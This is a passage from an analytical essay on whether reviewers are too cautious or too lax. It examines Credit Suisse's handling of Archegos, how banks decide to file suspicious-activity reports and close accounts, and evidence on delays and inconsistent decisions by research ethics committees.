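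In early 2021 the credit risk team lowered Archegos's credit rating while doubling its limit to $500 million. In February the team asked for another $1 billion in deposits. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", asked Archegos for $750 million and accepted $500 million, most of which the bank was already holding. Between 11 and 19 March, both teams approved payments of $2.4 billion to Archegos, which the bank owed because Archegos's shares had risen. The bank's contract also let it demand a larger deposit on three days' notice, but it never did so. Archegos defaulted a week after the payments.

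The credit risk team couldn't negotiate directly with Archegos, but it could have rejected the milder test, refused to raise the limit, and taken the dispute to the bank's most senior executives. The investigators found that senior risk staff did not support their junior colleagues with any urgency and often adopted the business's arguments. In October 2020 the credit risk team warned that a sudden demand for margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". The team was short of staff, and limit breaches had become routine. An internal audit that month counted about 1,000 open breaches across the bank's trading clients, most of them caused by market movements and open for an average of 100 days.

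The committee's papers in September 2020 listed that year's revenue from Archegos as $9.7 million and the possible loss as $921 million. By the earlier formula, demanding a proper deposit was worthwhile if the chance of such a loss was above about 1%, even if the demand was certain to drive Archegos away.

The bank paid for this investigation, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution. According to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, the report largely validated the bank's initial response. By then the bank had begun to punish those involved, ousting nine executives and recovering about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. But British and American regulators were also sharply critical of how the bank ran this business.

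The investigators declined to guess whether firmer action would have reduced the loss, but it probably would have. Archegos had told the credit risk team that its other banks all adjusted its deposits as prices moved, and Bloomberg notes that Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Credit Suisse had moved only four clients to adjustable deposits on swaps before the default but moved 195 in the 90 days afterwards, so technical obstacles don't explain the delay.

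### Why refused business stays out of sight

The bank failed to act on the danger from Archegos, which its own staff had spotted eight months earlier. A risk department willing to lose a client would have helped more than better risk models. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but it suggests that a bank can have the right committees, limits and job titles and still not be nearly cautious enough.

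Neither the case nor the statistics provide much evidence about needless refusals, because nobody has a list of the deals that risk departments turned down. In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli tested indirectly whether strong controls make banks give up profitable but risky business. They compared banks' share returns relative to risk and found that banks with high scores did better. The later version found no link between the index and share returns in normal years.

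The link with profits is some evidence against severe over-caution, since a bank that turned away a lot of good business should earn less. But banks that were already more profitable later scored higher on the index, so they may just have had more money to spend on risk officers. A bank could also refuse many sound deals and still earn more overall by avoiding one disaster, especially in a period that includes 2008.

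If Credit Suisse's credit risk team had got its way in September 2020 and Archegos had taken its business elsewhere, the decision would have looked like a mistake until the last week of March 2021. Archegos's holdings kept rising for another six months, and the sales staff could have pointed to the fees a competitor was earning.

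## Suspicious-transaction reports and closed accounts in banking compliance

Unlike Credit Suisse's risk staff, who were under pressure to keep a client, bank staff who look for money laundering are under pressure to be cautious. US banks must report customers they suspect of crime. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to file a report, but they almost never fine one for reporting an innocent customer. If one-sided penalties make reviewers too cautious, money-laundering compliance is a good place to look for the effect.

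### From an alert to a report

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday and $9,400 on Wednesday. US banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Splitting up a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. The bank's software can't distinguish structuring from two good days of sales, so it alerts the compliance department.

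An analyst looks at the account's history and may ask the owner about the money. Most alerts go no further. If the deposits still look odd, the analyst opens a case, and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). These reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which lets investigators at other agencies search them. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the bank must file if it has reason to suspect structuring and the sums add up to at least $5,000. It normally has 30 days to file. The bank can also close the account. If the owner is innocent, the report wastes people's time, and closing the account needlessly denies the owner service.

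*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, has the best figures on how often alerts lead to reports and law enforcement inquiries. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Among banks that kept track, the median bank had law enforcement follow up with it on about 4% of its SARs. At those rates, 10,000 alerts lead to about 400 reports and 16 inquiries. The institute wants lighter rules. The 4% also understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can read one without contacting the bank.

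The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on money-laundering compliance. A later Bank Policy Institute survey of 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, found that a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The survey counted the time staff spent reviewing a report and supervising the process as well as filling in the form.

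Banks and other businesses now file more suspicious activity reports than ever. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the total at 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. Banks and credit unions filed a little over half of those.

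Few of these reports start an investigation. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began with a report from a bank or other business, and about nine in ten of those reports were SARs. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the rules, estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 cases in 2025. These figures imply that about 275 cases began with a SAR, or one for every 17,000 SARs filed. The IRS is one of 464 agencies that can search FinCEN's database, so the share of SARs that start an investigation at any agency is higher, but nobody has published a comparable figure for all of them.

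The reports look far more useful when we look at how many investigations have one connected to them. In 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened that year, a bank or other business had filed at least one report on the main subject, although this includes routine cash reports. FinCEN also links 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime to SARs or cash reports. Both sets of figures can be right, because investigators often search the reports for someone they already suspect.

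### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when regulators fine banks only for failing to report laundering. In the model, a bank pays to check each transaction and again to file a report. The government then chooses how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

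The bank will report a transaction if

probability of laundering × probability that the government finds out × fine > cost of a report.

A higher fine therefore lowers the bank's threshold for reporting. With a large enough fine, it pays to report transactions that look innocent.

An invented example shows why this can backfire. Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering. The bank's checks cost $10 each and are right 90% of the time, so they flag 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 innocent ones. Each report costs $100 to file. In Takáts's model, the government investigates hardest where laundering is most likely. In this example, it uncovers 74% of the laundering among flagged transactions and 1% of the laundering among the rest.

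| Fine for a missing report | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Launderers prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing | 0 | None filed | 9 |
| $230,000 to $8.9 million | Reports what its checks flag | 1,080 | 8.3% | 67 |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | 9 |

When the bank reports every transaction, the government can't tell which ones the bank's checks found suspicious, even though those checks are as good as before. It therefore spreads its effort evenly, and prosecutions fall back to the level they would be at with no reports.

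In Takáts's model, fines should go down if laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more, so it is more likely to discover what a bank missed, and the same fine deters the bank more. Takáts also shows that if checking is expensive and reporting is cheap, no fine works well, because any fine large enough to make the bank check transactions will also make it report all of them. The remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Another suggestion is to temporarily exempt banks with good reporting records from fines.

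### Does the evidence fit?

Takáts compared fines, reports and prosecutions in the United States between 1996 and 2004. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold from 1996 to 2001, and FinCEN's own fines rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings of suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of laundering stayed about the same. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks seemed to be engaging in defensive filing, that is, filing reports to avoid trouble with regulators whether or not anything was suspicious.

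These trends fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they cover one country over a few years with no comparison group. Prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN issued its first fine for failing to file SARs. Investigators may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Prosecutors who used a SAR to convict a fraudster or drug dealer may also not have made laundering the main charge.

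A study of Italian banks has a stronger design. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used the same difference-in-differences method as Berg to study how inspections affected banks' reports. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities took action afterwards. The increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory would suggest. One explanation is that the pressure on Italian banks was still low enough for more of it to help, as it does between the first and second rows of the table, and an inspection also puts less pressure on a bank than a $50 million fine.

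The model also leaves out that investigators now search reports in a database. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal year 2025, and someone searching for a suspect's name can ignore the millions of reports on other people. In the model, reports only show the government where to look, so they become less useful when there are too many. Defensive filing therefore probably does much more damage to the search for new suspects than to investigations of known ones.

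### Why so many reports might be right

By the formula for the threshold, a 4% hit rate is high enough to justify filing if missing a useful report is at least 24 times as bad as filing a needless one. Each report takes 21.41 hours, so missing a useful one must be at least as bad as losing about 510 hours of a compliance officer's time. Catching a drug cartel's banker is surely worth more than that. The case for filing is weaker for the least suspicious reports, whose chance of being useful may be far below 4%.

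A report can also become useful long after the bank files it. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 to study suspected human smuggling. It also analysed 33,904 reports linked to online investment scams and found about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Many of these reports may never have prompted a call to the bank. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* points out that a bank cannot control whether anyone uses its reports well.

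Some banks have also been far too lax. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiring to launder money. For years, its automatic monitoring had left out most of the money customers moved through the bank. FinCEN fined only three institutions in fiscal year 2025, including TD, for a total of more than $1.3 billion. In August 2026 it fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its second penalty against the firm.

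TD's case is evidence against the view that banks are simply too cautious, but it also shows that defensive filing does little to protect a bank. Reporting every café owner who had a busy week wouldn't have helped TD, because its software didn't monitor most transactions. A bank can send FinCEN many weak reports about the transactions it checks and still miss serious crime among the ones it doesn't.

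Fines for honest mistakes are also rarer than the model implies. In 2014 FinCEN's director said the agency brought cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", according to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026). So one missing report is very unlikely to lead to a fine. Compliance staff may still file defensively, because nobody at the bank will criticise them for a needless report, and a missing one could look very bad if the customer is later arrested.

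### Closed accounts

A needless report costs the customer nothing directly. A closed account can leave someone unable to receive wages or pay rent.

A bank can have good reason to close an account even if it thinks the customer is probably innocent. If it earns $200 a year from the café owner and pays its compliance staff $60 an hour, a single 21-hour report costs more than six years of income from the account. Closing it also removes any risk of a fine. The bank doesn't bear the owner's much larger loss from a needless closure, and its loss (B in the formula) is so small that its threshold for closing accounts will be very low.

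Secrecy makes mistaken account closures hard to correct. The law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, because this could alert a criminal. Banks have been unsure how much they can tell a customer whose account they close. A customer who doesn't know which deposits raised suspicion can't explain them, so the bank may never find out that it was wrong.

Public figures on closures are scarce. Marijuana businesses are a partial exception, because banks that serve them file special suspicious activity reports. About 80% of these reports record only that the customer is in the marijuana trade and flag nothing suspicious, while about 13% record that the bank ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). The 13% is a share of reports, not of customers, and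 a bank may file many reports on a customer it keeps. The figures also don't show how many closures were mistakes.

The America First Policy Institute's *Recap* (2025) claims that outdated anti-money-laundering rules often force banks to close accounts over legitimate transactions. The institute campaigned for the government's policy on closures, so its claim isn't strong evidence of how often such closures happen. But the café owner's case shows why they could be common.

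### What US authorities changed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", meaning refusing or closing accounts because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order told bank regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and manuals. In 2026 three regulators adopted rules that stop them from pressing banks to drop customers for their views, or solely because a customer's lawful but politically disfavoured business might hurt the bank's reputation. Because these rules restrain regulators, they don't help a café owner whose own bank sees a suspicious pattern of deposits.

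The changes to reporting are more relevant to the café owner. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators said that banks don't have to file a SAR for deposits close to $10,000 unless they have reason to suspect structuring, and that they needn't separately review a customer after filing one. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity every 90 days, and many had come to treat repeated reviews as compulsory. Dropping these reviews should make it cheaper to keep a customer. But *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the guidance will make banks reconsider when to stop monitoring and act, which could lead to more closures.

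In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), a bank that had set up a proper compliance programme would generally face penalties only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. When weighing a penalty, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank gives law enforcement highly useful information. The proposal resembles Takáts's suggestion of a fine-free zone for banks that report well, but it would still not make needless reports costly. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described the whole package as proposed.

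Customers whose accounts are closed may also learn more about why. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), published with the bank regulators in September, says that a bank may tell customers that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, and may discuss the transactions, as long as it doesn't reveal that a SAR exists. Banks don't have to do this, but those that do will hear from some customers who have a good explanation for the transactions.

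### How to tell whether the threshold is wrong

As with other reviewers, the borderline cases show whether the threshold is right. If analysts recorded how likely they thought a crime was before the bank decided whether to file, someone could check several years later how many of the weakest reports had proved useful. If the right threshold is 1%, banks are filing too many reports when only one in 1,000 of the weakest proves useful, and too few when one in 20 does.

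That would require investigators to record which reports they use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that FinCEN gets only limited data on this, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Some of this data can be collected. In a separate study of cash reports, the GAO found that agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

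Doubling the dollar thresholds for filing suspicious activity reports would have cut the number filed in 2018 by 21%, according to FinCEN figures that the GAO cites. FinCEN already has the reports that would not have been filed, so it could check how often investigators used them. If they hardly ever did, the $5,000 minimum is too low.

Banks also need to check the alerts they dismiss. If each SAR in the 2017 survey came from a single alert, the 19 banks dismissed more than 15 million alerts. If 0.5% of these involved laundering, the banks missed about 77,000 cases. A second team could investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts without knowing what the first analyst decided. It should also sample transactions that the software never checks, which is where TD's problem was.

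FinCEN's 2025 guidance says that banks needn't record why they decided against filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). This saves work, but the lost evidence may make it harder to find out whether those decisions were right. For banks that want to keep a record, FinCEN suggests that a short note is usually enough. Adding the analyst's estimate of the probability of crime would take a few seconds.

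To check its account closures, a bank could pick 100 closed accounts at random, ask the customers to explain the transactions, and have someone who didn't make the original decision decide whether to reopen them. FinCEN could also check how often a customer's next bank files a SAR on them. If this is rare, the first bank is probably closing too many accounts, though FinCEN would have to allow for criminals who behave more carefully at the second bank.

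## Ethics committees that approve research on people

We have some direct evidence about the mistakes ethics committees make. Researchers have sent the same study to a dozen committees and compared their decisions, and US investigators have submitted a dangerous fake study to see which committees would approve it. But a hospital can't go back and run a clinical trial that its committee refused years ago to find out whether the refusal was a mistake, as a bank can by reopening a closed account.

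Congress made institutional review boards (IRBs) compulsory for much federally funded research in 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis. Penicillin became the standard treatment in 1943, but the men with syphilis didn't get it until a journalist exposed the study in 1972.

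Today, a researcher who wants to test a drug sends an institutional review board (IRB) a protocol (a detailed plan of the study), the consent form and the information sheet for participants. The IRB has at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist. They ask whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it.

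Outright refusals are rare. Committees in England usually give a "provisional" opinion, with a list of changes to make and questions to answer. In the United States, Coast IRB, a company that reviewed studies for a fee, refused one of 356 proposals in five years, according to data presented at a 2009 congressional hearing. Researchers therefore complain mostly about long waits and pointless changes. These count as needless refusals if they delay a sound study without making it safer.

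### Nobody has measured whether IRBs protect people

Two US agencies oversee institutional review boards (IRBs): the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). Neither had assessed how well IRBs protect participants, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The agencies check whether IRBs follow the rules, but they inspect few of the country's roughly 2,300 IRBs. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, OHRP averaged seven inspections a year and the FDA averaged 133.

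About half of OHRP's routine inspections found that the IRB had broken a rule. When the FDA sent warnings or imposed restrictions, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, but an IRB without these problems can still approve a dangerous trial.

Official bodies have been asking for better measures since 1998, though GAO accepts that they are hard to design. When a study harms someone, the fault may lie with the researcher, the company paying for the trial or the hospital staff, so the IRB's part is hard to isolate. Officials considered a national database of injuries to research participants, which might have let them compare IRBs, but dropped it after critics questioned whether the data would be comparable. An IRB that reviews cancer drug trials will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, even if it does its job just as well.

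GAO told the agencies to bring experts together to find a way to measure IRBs' effectiveness, and OHRP asked a federal advisory committee for its views. The committee's reply, SACHRP (2023), recommended more inspections, accreditation and training, but admitted that these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness". The committee said the kinds of abuse that led to the creation of IRBs seem to have become rarer, but it couldn't tell whether this was because of IRBs, better-educated researchers or greater openness. It also warned that IRBs might concentrate on whatever the government measured and neglect the rest, like schools that teach to the test.

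Academic research has the same gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014, none of which was a controlled trial. About three-quarters looked at administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants. The studies measured how long approval took, how often committees met, who sat on them and, in one case, how many sheets of A4 paper they used. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of decisions, but none defined these in a measurable way.

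Even so, some researchers probably never propose their worst ideas because they know an IRB will read them, just as Berg's loan officers may have stopped submitting hopeless applications. A study of what IRBs do with the protocols they receive would miss this benefit.

### Do IRBs delay trials?

The costs of review are easier to see than the benefits, but people disagree even about the costs. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) argues that slow ethics approval kills far more people than it saves. Pearce wants terminally ill patients to decide for themselves how much risk to accept in a trial. The IRB would make sure they had clear and complete information, but would no longer decide for them.

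Min-Fu Tsan, a research scientist in Virginia who has studied IRBs for many years, disagreed. According to Pearce's *Responses to Commentaries* (2026), Tsan said Pearce had no data showing that IRBs delay trials. He conceded that having each hospital's IRB review the same study might have caused some delay under the old system, but said new rules requiring a single IRB had solved this.

Pearce replied with figures from several studies:

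- In a multinational stroke trial, it took a median of 784 days to get from the first application to a regulator to the opening of a trial site.
- In a large US study with many sites, the median time from the first planning call to approval by a central IRB was 216 days.
- A project called Real-Time IRB cut the time an IRB took from 63 days to 18.8.

The 784 days include a lot of work unrelated to ethics committees, such as approval by drug regulators. The 216 days probably include time researchers spent preparing their documents. The Real-Time IRB figures are the best evidence because they show that an IRB took more than three times as long as it needed to.

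Even so, a faster IRB review doesn't always mean an earlier trial. Suppose a hospital needs 90 days to negotiate a contract with a drug company, and the IRB does its review during that time. Cutting the review from 63 days to 19 won't make the trial start sooner. If the hospital won't discuss the contract until the IRB has approved the study, the same change saves 44 days. To measure how much delay IRBs cause, researchers would need to know which approval each trial was waiting for, and none of these figures include that information.

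Tsan's claim about the single-IRB rule looks weak. The rule covers only federally funded studies at more than one US site, so it leaves out many trials paid for by drug companies. In a 2025 paper, Tsan had also called putting the rule into practice "daunting" and cited a workshop where participants complained that duplicate reviews were continuing.

But Pearce doesn't show that IRBs cause most of the deaths the article describes. Much of the article's evidence is about drug approval. Pearce cites a median gap of 1,004 days between US and Chinese approval of drugs for rare diseases, and more than 30,000 years of life lost in Europe because two cancer drugs arrived late. Those delays came from drug regulators and from health systems deciding what to pay for.

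Pearce's argument about thresholds is stronger. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of concluding that a useless drug works. Pearce cites an analysis which found that for pancreatic cancer, the best figure would be between 23.9% and 27.8%, because patients have so little to lose from trying a drug that fails. By the same reasoning, an IRB would be too cautious with dying patients if it tolerated no more risk in their trials than in trials on healthy volunteers. However, Pearce gives no evidence of how much risk IRBs accept in each kind of trial.

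A survey in India suggests that delays are common but seldom severe. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 22% of researchers and 27% of committee members said their committees consistently met timelines without significant delays, but only 11% of researchers and 4% of members said frequent delays seriously affected trials.

### How many lives does delay cost?

The most famous estimate, from a paper by Whitney and Schneider, is that regulatory delays to one heart-attack trial, ISIS-2, caused 6,538 deaths. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) examines that paper because other critics have used it to support much more sweeping claims.

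ISIS-2 tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. British hospitals enrolled patients much faster than American ones, and Whitney and Schneider blamed US regulation for the difference. If the Americans had kept pace, the trial would have finished sooner and doctors everywhere could have started using the treatment earlier. The number of lives lost is then

length of the delay × patients treated per year × share of them the treatment saves.

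Within five weeks, about 13.2% of the patients who received neither drug had died of heart disease or related causes, compared with 8.0% of those who received both, so the two drugs together saved about 52 lives per 1,000 patients. At that rate, 6,538 deaths from the delay would mean that about 126,000 patients missed out on both drugs. If the delay was six months, doctors would have had to be ready to treat about 250,000 patients a year. That many is possible for such a common disease, but the estimate depends on several doubtful assumptions.

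One assumption behind the estimate is that doctors were waiting for ISIS-2 before using streptokinase. An Italian trial had already shown in 1986, two years before ISIS-2 reported, that the drug saved lives. If half the patients would have received it at the same time anyway, the estimate falls to about 3,300.

Another assumption is that American hospitals would have matched British ones in recruitment under the same rules. The American hospitals may also have had less interest in the trial, or more patients whose doctors had already chosen a treatment.

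The estimate also has more to do with what committees require than with how long they take. An IRB could approve a trial in a day and still slow it down for years by requiring a consent form so long and alarming that patients refuse to join. In that case, a shorter form might speed up enrollment, but faster meetings would not.

The biggest problem with using ISIS-2 to estimate the harm from delaying research is that it was one of the great successes. It found a cheap way to save one heart-attack patient in 20. Most trials find nothing nearly as useful, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so the estimate overstates the expected harm from delaying a trial.

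Christie and colleagues took a different approach in Australia, where about 36,000 people die of cancer every year. Survival improves by about 1% a year, which they treated as 360 fewer deaths. Ethics review of one trial took about two months, so they concluded that the delay caused 60 deaths. This assumes that delaying one trial stops all progress against cancer. If the year's progress came from 100 equally useful trials, delaying one of them by two months would cause 0.6 deaths. The figure of 60 makes more sense as an estimate of the deaths caused by delaying all cancer research by two months, and even then only if research is responsible for the whole improvement in survival.

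None of these calculations gives a reliable total, but delay could still do great harm. A treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year saves about 83 a month, so a needless month spent reviewing its trial is worse than most of the harms an IRB prevents.

### What happened when the US dropped some reviews

In January 2019, the main US regulations on human research, called the Common Rule, began exempting more low-risk studies from review and stopped requiring IRBs to re-examine many approved studies every year. If those reviews had protected people, dropping them should have led to more harm.

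Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, examined audits from the 107 to 109 Department of Veterans Affairs facilities that do research on people. Between 2016 and 2024, the share of studies that were exempt rose from 6.1% to 21.9%. Among audited studies, the share that needed a repeat review fell from 83.2% to 46.9%.

Tsan concluded that the new rule had saved researchers work but weakened protection. Missing consent forms rose from 0.03% of those audited to 0.12%, and missing permissions to use health data rose from 0.56% to 0.85%. There were also two cases in 2024 of researchers continuing their research after their approval had lapsed, and none in 2016.

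The yearly figures don't support this conclusion very well. In 2018, before the new rule took effect, auditors found 85 missing consent forms among 82,849, or 0.10%. The rate in 2024 was barely higher, so most of the increase happened under the old rule. The rate also jumped to 0.39% in 2021, during the pandemic, and then fell back. Tsan had no comparison group of hospitals that stayed under the old rule, so other changes could explain the trend.

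The figures on serious harm are more informative. Tsan counted injuries and illnesses that IRBs judged to be serious, unexpected and probably caused by the research. Combining the years gives these totals:

| Period | Studies audited | Serious unexpected harms | Harms per 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018, before the change | 10,938 | 67 | 0.61 |
| 2020–2024, after the change | 16,879 | 95 | 0.56 |

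The rate hardly changed, which suggests that the dropped reviews weren't preventing much serious harm. But the numbers are too small to rule out an increase of about a quarter. An IRB is also less likely to hear about harm in exempt studies, because it doesn't oversee them.

Tsan told Kusterbeck in an interview that most serious unexpected harms happen because researchers make mistakes or don't follow the approved plan. This may be why repeat reviews made so little difference. A committee that rereads the plan once a year won't stop a researcher from ignoring it, but auditing what researchers do might.

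Rosenfeld (2025), reviewing Tsan's study, noted that there is still no accepted direct measure of how well research participants are protected. Detecting a small effect by counting injuries takes an enormous number of studies. Suppose that ethics review prevents one serious harm per 1,000 studies, cutting the rate from 0.6% to 0.5%. A randomised trial would need about 86,000 studies with review and 86,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the Department of Veterans Affairs has about 15,000 active studies.

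OHRP's director, Molly Klote, had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study parts of the new rule. The government disrupted this plan when it dismissed her in July 2025, six months after she became director, as Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*.

In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also proposed simplifying research rules by making agencies' requirements more consistent and matching oversight to a study's risk. The Veterans Affairs data give some support to lighter oversight of low-risk studies. They don't show whether an IRB could safely spend less time on a trial of a new drug, because such trials still need full review.

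### One trial, twelve committees

Some babies born very early need both frequent milk feeds and blood transfusions. Doctors disagree about whether to stop the milk during a transfusion. Some think feeding then raises the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that affects about 500 very premature babies a year in the UK and kills about a third of them. Others think stopping is more dangerous. Hospitals do both, so researchers designed a trial in which a computer would choose at random between the two practices.

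In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) tested ethics committees by sending the same application to 12 of them in the UK. The Health Research Authority, which runs the committees in England, had asked 88 committees whether they would take part in a blind comparison, and 27 had agreed. The members didn't know that this application was the test. When committees asked questions, the researchers gave them all the same information.

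The trial's one controversial feature was opt-out consent. Staff would explain the trial to parents and give them a two-page information sheet, and the baby would take part unless the parents objected. The researchers argued that this was suitable because every baby would receive ordinary care either way, and that it would produce a larger and more representative sample.

Nine committees eventually approved the trial and three refused. All three refused because of opt-out consent, which one committee described as "recruitment without consent". Four of the nine raised no concerns. Others approved the trial with additions. One wanted parents to have a card explaining how to opt out, another wanted a form for them to keep, and a third wanted staff to record the discussion in the baby's paper notes. If any of these additions was essential, most of the committees failed to require it.

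Ten of the 12 also objected to the information sheet's statement that babies outside the trial might face more risk than those in it. Most accepted a milder version. They may have been right to object, since Gale and colleagues concede that the evidence for this benefit is controversial. But the change also fits a wider complaint from Susan Morgan, who studies how researchers communicate with patients. She told Kusterbeck that IRBs seem to discourage any mention of possible benefits while demanding a detailed account of every conceivable risk. Such one-sided forms could also leave patients badly informed and lead them to turn down a good trial.

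The committees were fairly quick, with a median of 14 working days from meeting to final decision, not counting the time the researchers took to reply. The replies about the same trial ranged from 164 words to 5,227, so researchers can have to write about 30 times as much for one committee as for another.

Three of the 12 committees refused the trial and nine approved it, so two picked at random have a 41% chance of having reached opposite verdicts. At least a quarter of the committees were wrong, whether or not the trial was acceptable, but we can't tell from the experiment which ones. Running the trial wouldn't settle the question either, because the committees disagreed about whether parents must actively consent, and the number of babies who got sick wouldn't resolve that.

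SACHRP would dispute that anyone must have made a mistake. In its view, IRBs can justifiably reach different conclusions about the same study because they put different weight on principles such as respect for people's choices and the duty to do good. This is a fair defence of the committee members, who may all have reasoned carefully, but it doesn't justify the system. These committees all serve the same health service, and a real trial normally goes to only one of them. Whether parents have to sign a form shouldn't depend on which committee has a free slot. The Health Research Authority could decide whether opt-out consent is acceptable for this kind of trial and tell every committee. Gale and colleagues also see a need for guidance on opt-out consent, but they suggest that judging each case separately may work better than rigid rules from above.

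They also advise researchers to try another committee if they think a refusal was wrong. That limits the damage from needless refusals, but it also gives bad projects more chances to be approved. If each committee has a 75% chance of refusing a harmful study, and researchers can try three committees that judge it independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one approves it.

The experiment used only one trial, which had an unusual form of consent, so committees may disagree less about ordinary applications. The committees that volunteered may also have been more confident in their decisions than the 61 that didn't.

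### Comparing what committees talk about

The Health Research Authority runs its own comparisons, called Shared Ethical Debates. It sends a real application that has already been reviewed to around 20 committees, which know it is an exercise. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these debates, then did the same for the neonatal trial.

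They sorted everything the committees discussed into topics and gave each committee a consistency score, which is the share of its topics that more than half of the committees raised. For example, a committee that discussed 20 topics, six of which were common, would score 0.30. The table gives the average scores and the chance that two committees picked at random reached different verdicts.

| Study | Committees | Verdicts | Chance of different verdicts | Average consistency score |
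|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbs for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% | 0.35 |
| Milk feeds during transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% | 0.32 |

On the herbal medicine trial, the committees' verdicts differed about as often as coin tosses would. They raised 130 different topics, only eight of which came up in more than half of the meetings. Many of the rest concerned the wording of documents, with 37 about the information sheet and 11 about the consent form. Only one committee in all three exercises scored above 0.5. Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees spend a lot of time on matters that similar committees don't consider a problem.

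Many of those comments probably led to changes that protected nobody. If a comma or a phone number in an information sheet mattered much to patients' safety, more committees would have mentioned it. But useful comments can also lower a committee's score. Five of the 15 committees asked for evidence that the UK medicines regulator had approved the herbs. This was a sensible question about what patients would be swallowing, but it lowered their scores because most committees didn't ask it. A committee would also lose points for being the only one to spot a fatal flaw, and would get a perfect score if it made only one obvious comment.

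The verdicts also differed partly because of how the exercise was set up. Committees in the Shared Ethical Debates couldn't question the researchers, and in the neonatal trial most objections disappeared once the researchers had answered them. Some committees seem to have tried extra hard because they knew they would be compared, while others said surprisingly little. The neonatal experiment avoided both problems and its committees still disagreed a lot, so these flaws can't explain all of the disagreement. Trace and Kolstoe couldn't find a clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions led to different decisions.

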